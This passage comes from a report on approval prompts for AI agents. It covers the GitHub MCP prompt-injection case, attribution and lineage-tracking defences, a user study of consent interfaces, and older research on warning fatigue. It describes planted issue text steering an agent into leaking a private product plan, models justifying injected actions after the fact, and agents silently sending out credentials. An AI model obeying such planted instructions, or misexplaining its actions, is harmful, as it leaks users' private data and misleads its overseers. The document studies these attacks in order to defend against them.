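For the same reason, Invariant did not consider this a flaw in the server's code, and argued that GitHub could not fix it by changing the server alone. It recommended a rule restricting the agent to one repository per session. To enforce that rule, software has to compare the repository named in each call with those in earlier calls, but a saved "yes" for a tool doesn't record a repository. Invariant was selling software that enforces such rules, although its argument does not depend on the product.

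GitHub has since added several protections. In August, its remote server began scanning the inputs of tool calls that involve public repositories (GitHub, 2025). If the scan finds a secret, such as a token, key or credential, the server blocks the call by default, although most users can bypass the block. The scan would probably not have caught a salary or a plan to move abroad, and GitHub warns that it does not stop leaks of other data.

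In December, GitHub (2025) announced further changes:

- The server removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden text from issues and pull requests by default. Instructions written in ordinary visible sentences can still get through.
- An optional Lockdown mode withholds text in public repositories from people without push access, meaning permission to change the code directly.
- Users can enable individual tools instead of whole groups. Someone who needed only two particular tools, one for reading files and one for reading pull requests, previously had to load 27.

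The third change was mainly meant to save space in the model's context, but it also removes paths, since the agent can't call a tool that the client hasn't loaded.

Lockdown mode deals most directly with Invariant's attack. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) tried it in August on issues in GitHub's own public repository. The server returned an outsider's issue in full with the mode off, but the request failed with it on. The request also failed for an issue whose author probably had push access, apparently because the tester's account wasn't allowed to check the author's permissions. Classmethod concluded that the mode suits people protecting their own repositories but is poorly suited to reading other people's.

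Even maintainers would lose useful content in Lockdown mode. In the tracker example, it would hide the planted paragraph, but also every genuine bug report from an outsider, and those may be most of what the user wanted summarised.

Models have become harder to mislead as well. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested 72 injection scenarios ten times each for Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against newer Claude models with auto mode on. Even with permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards, the average success rate was 0.09%. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with Codex's automated reviewer and 19.03% with full access.

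These results suggest that Invariant's planted issue would be much less likely to work on a current Claude model, but they don't rule out other attacks. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks tailored to a newer model might succeed more often. The scenarios also used browser tools and did not reproduce the GitHub case.

Old "Always allow" settings can still weaken the newer protection in Claude Desktop's Auto mode. If the user had set the pull-request tool to "Always allow", Auto mode would normally run the call without its automated check, as it would for `issues.comment`.

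### How common are broad grants?

The best figures come from Claude Code and mostly concern shell commands. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. It reported that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. Anthropic treats these two kinds of rule as practically equivalent. A rule allowing Python lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes or uploads files.

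It is unclear from the wording whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written rules. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of rule writers, about a quarter of active users had written a very broad rule. Either way, the share of users with a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

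About 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 62% includes people who did this only once, and some of the permissions they granted may have been narrow, such as permission to run a project's tests. The 25% is stronger evidence of routine use because those sessions all began without ordinary prompts.

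Anthropic published these numbers to support making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to emphasise how little people used manual approval. Still, it has direct access to usage data that outside researchers lack. The figures don't show how many people permanently allow MCP tools, or how many of those people have several servers connected.

UpGuard (2026), a security company, reported similar evidence from more than 18,000 Claude settings files in public GitHub repositories, finding that one in five developers let coding agents perform high-risk actions without oversight. This sample is less reliable than Anthropic's, because developers don't normally publish their local settings files, and those who do may be less careful than most. According to UpGuard, broad rules can also arise without anyone planning them. To avoid asking about each small variation of a command, Claude may propose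 a rule that covers any arguments, such as fetching any web address or running any Python script, and the user accepts it.

Users seem to approve more actions automatically as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent more autonomy. Some of this may be consent fatigue, but it may also be reasonable trust in an agent that has worked well so far. The usage figures don't distinguish between the two.

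None of these figures measures harm. The closest evidence on harm comes from Zhong and colleagues, who collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub issues, and about two-thirds involved Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. The researchers classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. They labelled the first 100 by hand, then used an agent to label the full set and reviewed its output.

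Inadequate user review was a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, users had let actions run automatically, and in 31 they had approved prompts that did not make the consequences clear, with a slight overlap between the two groups. Other causes included mistakes by the model, in 130 reports, and prompt injection, in 21. Automatic approval is therefore a risk even when nobody is attacking, because it removes a chance to catch the agent's own errors.

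In one of the study's examples, an unclear approval prompt could have led to a broad grant. A user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt displayed a long shell script and included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that rewrites files in place. Accepting that option to finish the replacement would have saved permission for the whole type of edit.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to choose "always allow". The 80 reports make this plausible, but they can't establish how often it happens. They show that automatic approval contributes to real losses, but not how much it raises the risk, because people post about disasters far more than about uneventful sessions and nobody knows how many automatically approved sessions caused no damage. The reports also concern files, so they can't be used to estimate how often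 data leaks from one MCP server through another. Such leaks may be especially hard to count because users can miss them. In 8% of the cases where the researchers could tell what the user knew, the user never noticed the harm, typically because the agent had silently sent out credentials.

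## Can a prompt show which earlier tool output led to a write?

An ordinary approval prompt can't show which earlier tool output led to a write. The model sends the client a tool name and arguments with no record of where they came from, so the client can display only those. In the tracker example, even a prompt containing the full text of the private plan wouldn't show the user what led the model to try to post it. The user lacks provenance, the record of which earlier outputs a piece of data or an action came from.

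The client can keep a complete list of what the agent read and when, but it can't trace how the model got from those outputs to the next call, because the model works from all of them at once.

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to email a contract to Alice. Its context contains her address from a trusted directory, an out-of-date entry from memory and an untrusted note that names other recipients. The agent may well choose the right address, and a prompt showing it would look fine. But the call could still be sensitive to the note, which might have determined the recipient if the directory lookup had failed.

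Researchers tested several open-weight models on 450 tasks of this kind. In 2.4% of comparisons, a model chose correctly with all the evidence, chose wrongly once the researchers removed one valid piece, and chose correctly again when they also removed the unauthorised material. The researchers built the tasks to provoke this, so the figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. But the result does mean that a correct-looking call is weak evidence that the agent ignored the planted text.

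He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, consider it unsafe to have the agent explain itself in the prompt, because a compromised model can justify a harmful action after the fact and make it sound sensible. Dziemian and colleagues give the same warning. In the tracker example, the agent might explain that the reporter needs the plan as background for the bug, which is roughly the reason given in the planted paragraph. The user would then be reading the attacker's argument in the client's own dialog. Many clients keep a history of tool calls that the user can open, but Dziemian and colleagues think these logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

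Servers could supply some of the missing information. In March, the Model Context Protocol project listed a draft proposal, written by people at GitHub and OpenAI, for labels describing how trustworthy and how sensitive data is. A working group was also due to discuss whether servers should label each response as well as each tool. Such a label could mark the issues as public text that anyone can write, but it couldn't show whether the agent had acted on them. Michael and Roesner found formally grounded rules, such as those based on information-flow labels, in about half of the research proposals they reviewed but almost nowhere in the five commercial agents.

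### Where the data came from

"Which output led to this write?" combines two questions. In the tracker example, the words of the comment came from the private plan, while the decision to post a comment came from the twelfth issue. Software can trace the words fairly well, but the decision is much harder to trace.

The client can match the arguments of a call against earlier outputs if the agent copies text word for word. That would work for a plan pasted whole into a comment, but it fails once the agent summarises or rephrases the plan, which language models do well.

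Taint tracking is an older security technique for following data through a program. It marks data at its source and passes the mark along whenever the program copies the data or computes something from it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains why this doesn't carry over directly to agents. A tracker can follow values as a conventional program moves them between memory locations, but a language model writes new text. The model may also use what it has read only to choose the next tool, in which case no word of the source appears in the call. The paper's system, NeuroTaint, looks for both kinds of influence, but it audits runs offline, so it can't help a user who is deciding whether to approve a call.

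A safe shortcut is to assume that everything in the context influenced everything the model wrote afterwards. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) uses this rule, so a model's response carries the labels of every message the model received. The paper describes the rule as sound but possibly "overly conservative". The rule never misses a source, but once the agent has read twelve issues, a page of search results and a private plan, every later call carries the labels of all of them. Software can use these labels to block calls, but a prompt based on them would give the user a list of everything the agent had read.

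### What caused the action

One can test whether a tool output caused a call by changing the output and seeing whether the agent still makes the call. AttriGuard, built by He and colleagues, uses this test. When the agent proposes a call, AttriGuard reruns the step from the same history, but with the tool outputs rewritten to keep their facts and weaken anything that works as an instruction. If the agent proposes roughly the same call again, the user's request was probably enough to produce it. If the call disappears or changes substantially, AttriGuard attributes the original call to something in the tool outputs.

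In the tracker example, the agent would probably still summarise the issues in the second run but would have no reason to post a comment. The test roughly doubles the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes and providers charge for). It also treats the tool outputs as a group, so it wouldn't single out the twelfth issue. Removing the outputs one at a time could do that, but it takes more computation as the run gets longer. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which this approach took about 41 passes through a model for each question.

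Liu and colleagues looked for a method that needs less compute. It ranks the earlier steps with small models and doesn't need access to the agent's own model. They built a benchmark of 1,396 questions about actions that agents had taken, each with one earlier step annotated as the source. Their best system picked the right step 64.5% of the time on the questions held back for testing, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the larger models they tried. Newer models might do better.

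The average conceals a large difference between kinds of question:

| Question about the action | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which step led to this unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| Which policy was this action based on? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did this argument come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure led to this? | 41.6% | 22.2% |

The good result in the first row comes from a case where the auditor already knows the action was unsafe and only has to find the source. A user facing an approval prompt doesn't yet know whether the action is unsafe. The third row is closer to what the user needs, and even the better system there was wrong about a third of the time. When Liu and colleagues' system got an argument's origin wrong, it usually chose a later step that repeated the value. In one case, a customer's ZIP code first appeared in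 an order record, but the system selected a step where the agent reused it.

People don't always agree on the source either. Two reviewers checked the annotations, and at least one questioned the chosen source in 17.6% of cases, each time because another step was also plausible. These methods also work from the visible history of the run, so identifying the step that contains the basis for an action doesn't prove what happened inside the model.

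Even if a client could identify perfectly which tool output led to a write, the user would still need to know whether the write was authorised. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) shows that these are separate questions, using the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent has to look the number up with a banking tool, so the tool's output necessarily influences the transfer, but the user still chose Alice. If a planted instruction changes the recipient to Mallory, the transfer also depends on a tool output, but nobody authorised it.

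The researchers built 24 matched cases in which they moved one necessary value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result and kept the action the same. They scored how strongly the action depended on outside text compared with the user's request. This harmless move shifted the score towards the range typical of attacks in all 24 cases, with both scoring models. On average, it shifted the score further than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one. They also ran AttriGuard on matched cases, and it blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

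A prompt warning that "this action depends on text from a tool" would be accurate but not very useful, because much of what people want from an agent depends on text from tools. To judge the call, the user has to compare its effect with what they asked for.

### Local and cumulative violations

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents an approval prompt designed around that comparison. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file named `report.csv`. It then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

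Nothing in that last request looks wrong. The user has permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and an auditor would expect a report. The action breaks the user's instructions only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, meaning an action that looks permitted alone but breaks the user's instructions when considered with earlier steps. A local violation is visible in the call itself, such as a message to a recipient the user has ruled out. Displaying the recipient prominently in the prompt may be enough to expose a local violation, but it does not reveal the problem in the invoice case, where the recipient is correct.

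The tracker example falls between the two. If the user had said that the agent must not post anything, the comment would be a local violation, and the tool's name would be enough to reveal it. If the user had said only that nothing from the private documents may leave the company, whether the user could spot a violation would depend on what the agent wrote. The user would easily recognise a plan pasted in full under its own title, but might not recognise three bland sentences about upcoming features without knowing that the agent had taken them from the plan.

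### How a file inherits its ancestry

Hossain and colleagues' system keeps a record of every tool call, with its actual arguments and effects, and never relies on the agent's description of what it did. From this record it builds a lineage graph, which links each file or other item to the items it came from. When the agent writes a new item from *k* inputs, the new item inherits the ancestry of all of them:

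*L*(new item) ⊇ *L*(input 1) ∪ *L*(input 2) ∪ … ∪ *L*(input *k*)

Here *L* is the set of sources behind an item, and ⊇ means that the new item's set contains at least everything on the right. The rule only ensures that a sensitive source can't drop out of the record. It doesn't assume that the agent copied something from every input.

To apply this to the six tools, suppose the user asks for a document that summarises the open issues and is to be emailed to an outside contractor, and says that nothing from the product plans may go out. The planted paragraph in the twelfth issue leads the agent to include the plan.

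| Call | What the agent does | Recorded ancestry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `issues.read` | Reads twelve issues | The public issues |
| `docs.search` | Searches the documents | The search results |
| `docs.read` | Opens the product plan | The private plan |
| `docs.write` | Writes "Issue summary" | The issues, the search results and the plan |
| `mail.send` | Sends "Issue summary" to the contractor | Everything behind "Issue summary" |

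An ordinary prompt for the last call would show an expected file going to an expected person. With the lineage record, the client could add that the agent wrote the file after reading the private plan, which the user needs to know.

The example also shows that the rule can't distinguish reading the plan from using it. The record would be identical if the agent had opened the plan, found it irrelevant and written an innocent summary. The client could report only that the file might contain material from the plan, and the user would have to open the file to find out. The problem grows as people connect more servers. If the agent has used twenty read tools in a long session, a strict version of the rule would link every new document to all twenty.

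The other weakness is that ancestry shows which data went into a write but not what caused it. The table lists the public issues and the private plan as ancestors of the same file, without showing which supplied the content and which supplied the idea. Still, a user who has forbidden sending anything from the plans can refuse the email without knowing who suggested it.

Before a consequential action, the system works out the combined effect and compares it with the user's instructions. The result is "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". "Unknown" covers cases where the record is incomplete, so that missing evidence isn't treated as a sign of safety.

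### A study of four approval prompts

Hossain and colleagues then tested whether people make better decisions when they see this information. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces:

- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The second interface added the exact arguments of the call.
- The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of events in order of time.
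- The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the consequence of the action.

In the invoice case, the fourth interface quotes the user's restriction at the top. The file's history and the exact transfer awaiting approval appear below it. Directly above the buttons, the interface shows a short statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. It highlights the events that support this statement, and the user can open them. The interface leaves the user to judge whether the action is a violation.

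Each participant did two practice trials and then made 12 decisions, six about legitimate requests and six about unsafe ones, for a total of 960 decisions across all participants. The requests concerned email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, and the agents' runs were up to 12 steps long. The researchers also asked comprehension questions and measured workload with a standard questionnaire, on which a higher score means a more demanding task.

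| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision | Workload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| With arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| With chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| With consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

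People using the conventional prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests. The rate was almost 12 percentage points lower when the prompt showed the arguments, so the Cursor releases that left them out are a concern. VS Code's dialog, which shows the tool name and input parameters, is closest to the second interface. None of the three clients documents an approval prompt like the third or fourth.

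The comparison between the third and fourth interfaces is the most informative, because they contained the same facts. Participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence statement. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimated a difference of −7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to 3.8. The statement may prevent many unsafe approvals, make no difference, or even slightly increase them. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

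About three-quarters of the fall from 55.0% to 24.2% had happened by the third interface. Giving people the user's instructions and the history seems to matter more than arranging them well, although the paper gives intervals only for the last comparison. Part of the case for the arrangement is that people decided about five seconds faster with the consequence statement than with the log, though the interval for that difference just excluded zero.

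Results for different kinds of violation are even less certain, because the groups are small and overlap. Participants approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations with the consequence statement, compared with 29 of 80 with the log. For local violations, the figures were 7 and 10 out of 40. In the longest runs, which had 12 steps, they were 13 and 20 out of 60, which fits the idea that logs are hardest to use when they are long.

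But when the violation depended on a chain across several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface. This is disappointing because the design was supposed to make such chains visible. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may compress too much when data passes through several files, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better, but they haven't tested either.

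Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, a much higher share than in normal use. Frequent attacks give participants a reason to stay alert. Someone at work may approve hundreds of harmless calls before meeting a bad one, and people tend to stop looking for threats they rarely see. The volunteers also had nothing of their own at stake. Real users might take more care over their own documents, or less because they are in a hurry. The ranking of the four interfaces is probably more reliable than the percentages.

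### Can software write the statement correctly?

The participants always saw accurate consequence statements. In a real client, software would have to generate these statements, and users would not see any violation it missed. Hossain and colleagues therefore tested their monitor separately, without human reviewers.

The monitor was tested at 120 points in agents' runs where the next action would break the user's instructions, and at 120 matching points where it would not. These were scripted variants of 24 pairs of scenarios, so they aren't 240 independent tests. The monitor detected 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alarms. It detected 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones.

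With its lineage links removed, the monitor detected only 60.0% of cumulative violations, and with no record of earlier steps it detected 20.0%. When it had no access to the user's instructions and could only look for generally sensitive actions, it detected 37.5% and raised three times as many false alarms. To warn about cumulative violations, a client therefore needs a record of what the user ruled out as well as where the data has been. Many people never state a restriction like "summary totals only", and the monitor would then have little to compare the action with.

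The researchers also used the monitor as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns without asking anyone. They tested it on two agents based on small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Without the gate, the agents carried out unauthorised actions in 52 and 58 of 120 malicious runs, compared with 6 and 7 with it. The gate also caused each agent to complete four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. Current frontier models would probably follow far fewer planted instructions even without a gate, so a Claude or GPT user would probably see a smaller reduction.

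Incomplete records are the main obstacle to using this with several MCP servers. When the researchers withheld part of the record, the monitor's detection rate for cumulative violations fell to 63.8%. Blocking every unknown then reduced the share of legitimate runs that the agent completed to 76.7%. A client can record the calls it sends and the outputs it receives, but not what happens inside a server. If the document server merges two files, or a colleague pastes the plan into a shared note, the client has no record of the link. It also has no record of the links for a file the agent wrote last week, unless it saves its lineage records between sessions.

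Speed is less of an obstacle. When the record was complete, a check added a median of 24 milliseconds and needed no further calls to a language model.

### A clearer display can make people too confident

An accurate statement helps only if people keep checking it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of how people review an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and shows a trace of its steps with screenshots. Participants in the second and third studies judged finished answers rather than approving actions, so the results apply to approval prompts only indirectly.

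In the first study, people using the existing display missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price it couldn't find, and only three of the six participants noticed. Another participant, ordering a pizza, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart contained two. Such errors are the practical reason for building a prompt from recorded events rather than from the agent's account.

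The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the gaps may partly reflect harder questions. More usefully, participants said they often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. The same could easily happen in the tracker example, where searching the documents and opening one both look like sensible steps before commenting on a bug.

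For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with links into the full trace. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one, though with so few people this difference could be chance. Overall accuracy was similar, at 77% with the new display and 73% with the old. When participants missed an error, however, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old.

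The way the researchers made the checklist may be part of the explanation. They based it on the agent's trace, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist marked it as met. They suspect that the prominent green ticks contributed to the false confidence.

Hossain and colleagues found that participants' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence statement than with the log. But the statements were always correct, so the study couldn't show how people respond to a wrong one. The researchers warn that people could trust a confident but mistaken summary too much, and they propose a study with deliberately wrong or incomplete statements. Until someone runs it, a client that adopts this design should at least let users open the evidence and should mark any gaps in the record.

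### What careful reading costs

The more informative prompts also take longer to answer. Multiplying the median times by 100 gives a rough idea of the cost for someone who faces many prompts:

| Interface | Time for 100 prompts |
| --- | --- |
| Conventional prompt | 27 minutes |
| With arguments | 39 minutes |
| With chronological log | 64 minutes |
| With consequence statement | 55 minutes |

The real totals would probably be higher for people who kept reading with the same care, because a few slow decisions raise the average above the median. But many people would speed up after the first dozen prompts, which would reduce both the time spent and, presumably, the gain in safety.

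The consequence statement takes about 28 minutes longer per 100 prompts than the conventional prompt. In the study, where 50 of every 100 requests were unsafe, it would prevent about 15 unsafe approvals per 100 requests, which is well worth the extra time. If only one request in 100 were unsafe and people behaved exactly as they did in the study, preventing each unsafe approval would take about an hour and a half of extra reading. At one in 1,000, it would take about 15 hours.

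Participants also refused more legitimate requests with the consequence statement (14.2%) than with the conventional prompt (8.3%). In 1,000 requests, almost all of them legitimate, that would mean roughly 140 unnecessary refusals instead of 80, each interrupting work the user wanted done.

It might be reasonable to spend fifteen hours to keep a product plan from being published or a production database from being lost, but few people would spend that long supervising an agent that renames files. Detailed prompts therefore make most sense for the few calls with serious consequences. A client that showed one for every call would give its users a strong reason to click "always allow".

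## What did research on browser warnings and phone permissions find?

Web browsers and phones showed people security dialogs long before AI agents did, and researchers have run experiments on these dialogs since at least 2006. People heed some of them most of the time, but when a dialog appears often and rarely matters, many people dismiss it within a couple of seconds. Approval prompts for agents look more like this second kind.

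### Browser warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), the largest study here, recorded how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox, mostly in May and June 2013. The data came from users who had agreed to share usage statistics, most of whom presumably weren't thinking about an experiment when a warning appeared.

The study covered three kinds of warning. Malware warnings appear before a site that serves harmful software, and phishing warnings before one that tricks visitors, for instance into giving up a password. SSL warnings appear when the browser can't verify a site's identity, which may mean that someone is intercepting the connection or just that the owner misconfigured the site. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue to the site.

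| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users continued past most of Chrome's SSL warnings but turned back at more than nine in ten of Firefox's malware warnings, so people do not always ignore warnings.

One likely reason is that SSL warnings were more often false. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were for sites that were dangerous, whereas an earlier study had found that 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered a false SSL warning. Users may have learned which types of warning to believe, although Akhawe and Felt could not tell which of the SSL warnings in their data were false.

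The gap between the two browsers' SSL warnings is harder to explain. The warnings' appearance probably contributed. Chrome also gave users no way to continue in 20% of cases, compared with 1% in Firefox. Chrome's cases included sites such as PayPal, where people might have been especially careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that the lack of a way to continue could account for at most 15 of the 37 percentage points.

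Firefox also saved exceptions by default, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one faulty site but visits another nine times. In Firefox, that person sees two warnings and dismisses one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome, the same browsing produces ten warnings and nine dismissals, a rate of 90%. Similarly, an agent client that saves "always allow" answers stops showing prompts that people would have approved, so its approval rate can fall without anyone becoming more careful.

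Chrome's data also show signs of fatigue. The most common SSL error, a certificate from an unknown issuer, made up 56% of the warnings, and users clicked through 81.8% of the time. Expired certificates made up 17.6%, and users clicked through 57.4% of the time. About half of the click-throughs came within 1.7 seconds for the common error and within 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. This fits the idea that people pay less attention to warnings they see often, but the errors also differ in other ways. Some sites always use a certificate from an unknown issuer, whereas an expired certificate may surprise a regular visitor.

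Several smaller findings bear on the design of agent prompts:

- Almost nobody opened the details. Users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and no one in the Firefox data opened "Technical Details". Chrome described the specific error in the main text, and click-through varied by 24 points between errors. Firefox left it to a later dialog, where the error made little difference. Cursor's design, with the arguments of a call behind an arrow, probably means that most users never see them.
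- Extra clicks did little to deter people. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome's rate was higher. People seem to decide once and then click as many times as necessary.
- Defaults mattered. Firefox's exception dialog had a ticked box for saving the exception permanently, and users unticked it about 21% of the time. That is a sizeable minority making a deliberate choice, but most left a permanent exception in place.

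Technical skill did not reliably make people more cautious. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. Users of Chrome's nightly test version dismissed 54.8% of malware warnings, compared with 23.2% for users of the ordinary version. The pattern did not hold for every warning, and the researchers only assumed that these groups were more skilled. Still, the results are a reason not to count on programmers to read agent prompts more carefully than other people.

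Akhawe and Felt's review of earlier experiments suggests that laboratory studies can overstate how often people ignore warnings. Laboratory participants had dismissed 55% to 80% of SSL warnings in slightly older versions of Firefox, compared with 33% in the field. In one experiment, 46% of participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In another, which involved a bank's website, 53% of all participants continued, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. The same bias may have inflated the number of unsafe approvals in Hossain and colleagues' study of agent prompts.

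### Why people stop reading

At least three mechanisms are involved, and they call for different remedies.

The best-known finding is that people become habituated to warnings, and a uniform design makes this worse. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) cites an experiment by Kim and Wogalter in which people became more alert when a new warning design replaced a familiar one, but became habituated again when the old design returned.

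Bravo-Lillo and colleagues produced an extreme form of the effect in an experiment. They paid people to answer as many copies of a dialog as they could in five minutes. At first only the "yes" button worked, and a status field counted the dialogs answered. Halfway through, the field changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early for the same pay. Only 14% of the people using an ordinary dialog followed the instruction the first time it appeared.

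A second group saw the instruction after 22 dialogs, and only 13% followed it immediately. Seeing more dialogs therefore made no visible difference, which suggests that most of the habituation had happened by the 22nd. An agent can produce 22 approval prompts in an afternoon.

The wording in the status field had also changed with every dialog, because it included the running count, but changing text inside a familiar frame was not enough to keep people reading. This matters for agents because their prompts also keep the same frame and buttons while the arguments vary. However, the experiment probably exaggerates how fast habituation sets in at work, since the researchers had asked for speed and the early messages were useless.

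The second mechanism is carry-over from one dialog to others that resemble it. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and button labels that presented the choice as voluntary made people less likely to consent, which was unexpected because research in social psychology suggests that politeness helps. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell argue that years of compulsory licence agreements had taught people to accept anything that looked like one. They used response times and help-page visits to separate considered answers from automatic ones, which is indirect evidence of what people were thinking.

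If they are right, people bring habits to an agent's first approval prompt, and cookie banners are a likely source of those habits. In *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) used a browser extension to vary the banners people saw during ordinary browsing. Users accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the design did not push them to. Some may have been happy to share the data, so this rate does not measure habit alone.

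Carry-over could be stronger within a single client, because every server's tools share the same dialog. Someone who has allowed `docs.search` thirty times has practised the same click that would allow `issues.comment`.

In rational neglect, by contrast, the user may notice the warning but decide that reading it isn't worth the time. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) calls people's rejection of security advice "entirely rational", because everyone has to make the effort every day but only a few people would ever have come to harm. In Herley's example, it makes little sense to give all users a daily task to spare 0.01% of them a modest annual loss.

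This argument is strong for warnings that are nearly always false, but weaker when the possible loss is large, such as the publication of a company's product plan. Approving everything can also be rational for the user but harmful overall, because the user may not bear the consequences of a mistake. An employee who saves ten minutes this way gets the whole benefit, while the employer or a customer bears much of the risk.

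Changing a dialog's appearance may reduce habituation, and making it look less like a licence agreement may reduce carry-over. Neither change would do much about rational neglect. To reduce that, the client has to prompt the user less often or about things that are more likely to matter.

### Permissions that people accepted without understanding

In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues studied this page in *Android Permissions* (2012). They surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed 25 others, whom they also watched installing apps on their own phones.

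In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 participants observed, 4 (about 17%) looked at the permissions, 10 did not look but knew the list existed, and 10 did not know about it. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so this agreement makes the survey figure more credible, although 24 is a small group.

Three of the ten participants who knew about the permission list volunteered that they used to read it. Another participant had worried about apps that wanted location data, but stopped worrying because so many of them asked for it. About 90% of apps displayed a permission warning at the time, so users could learn almost nothing from seeing one about whether an app was unusual.

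The survey also tested whether people understood the permissions. Each respondent answered three multiple-choice questions, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones. More than half of the answers included at least one correct choice, so many people had a rough idea of what a permission allowed but misjudged its limits.

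The large category heading above each permission caused some of the confusion. The permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money". About 35% of respondents correctly answered that the app could place calls, but 32% thought it could charge purchases to their credit card. Clients could cause similar confusion if they begin to display MCP's tool hints. A user who sees `issues.comment` labelled as non-destructive might reasonably conclude that it is harmless.

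A fifth of the interviewed participants could describe specific occasions when permissions had led them to cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggest that this careful minority could protect others by writing reviews, which most participants did read. Reviews might also help people choose an MCP server, but they can't help with an individual tool call, because its arguments are new and usually only one person sees them.

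### Requests that people could not see

Phones later began asking for permission when an app first tried to use something sensitive, which gives the user some idea of what the access is for. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) examined whether the user's answer to that first prompt reliably predicted what they wanted afterwards.

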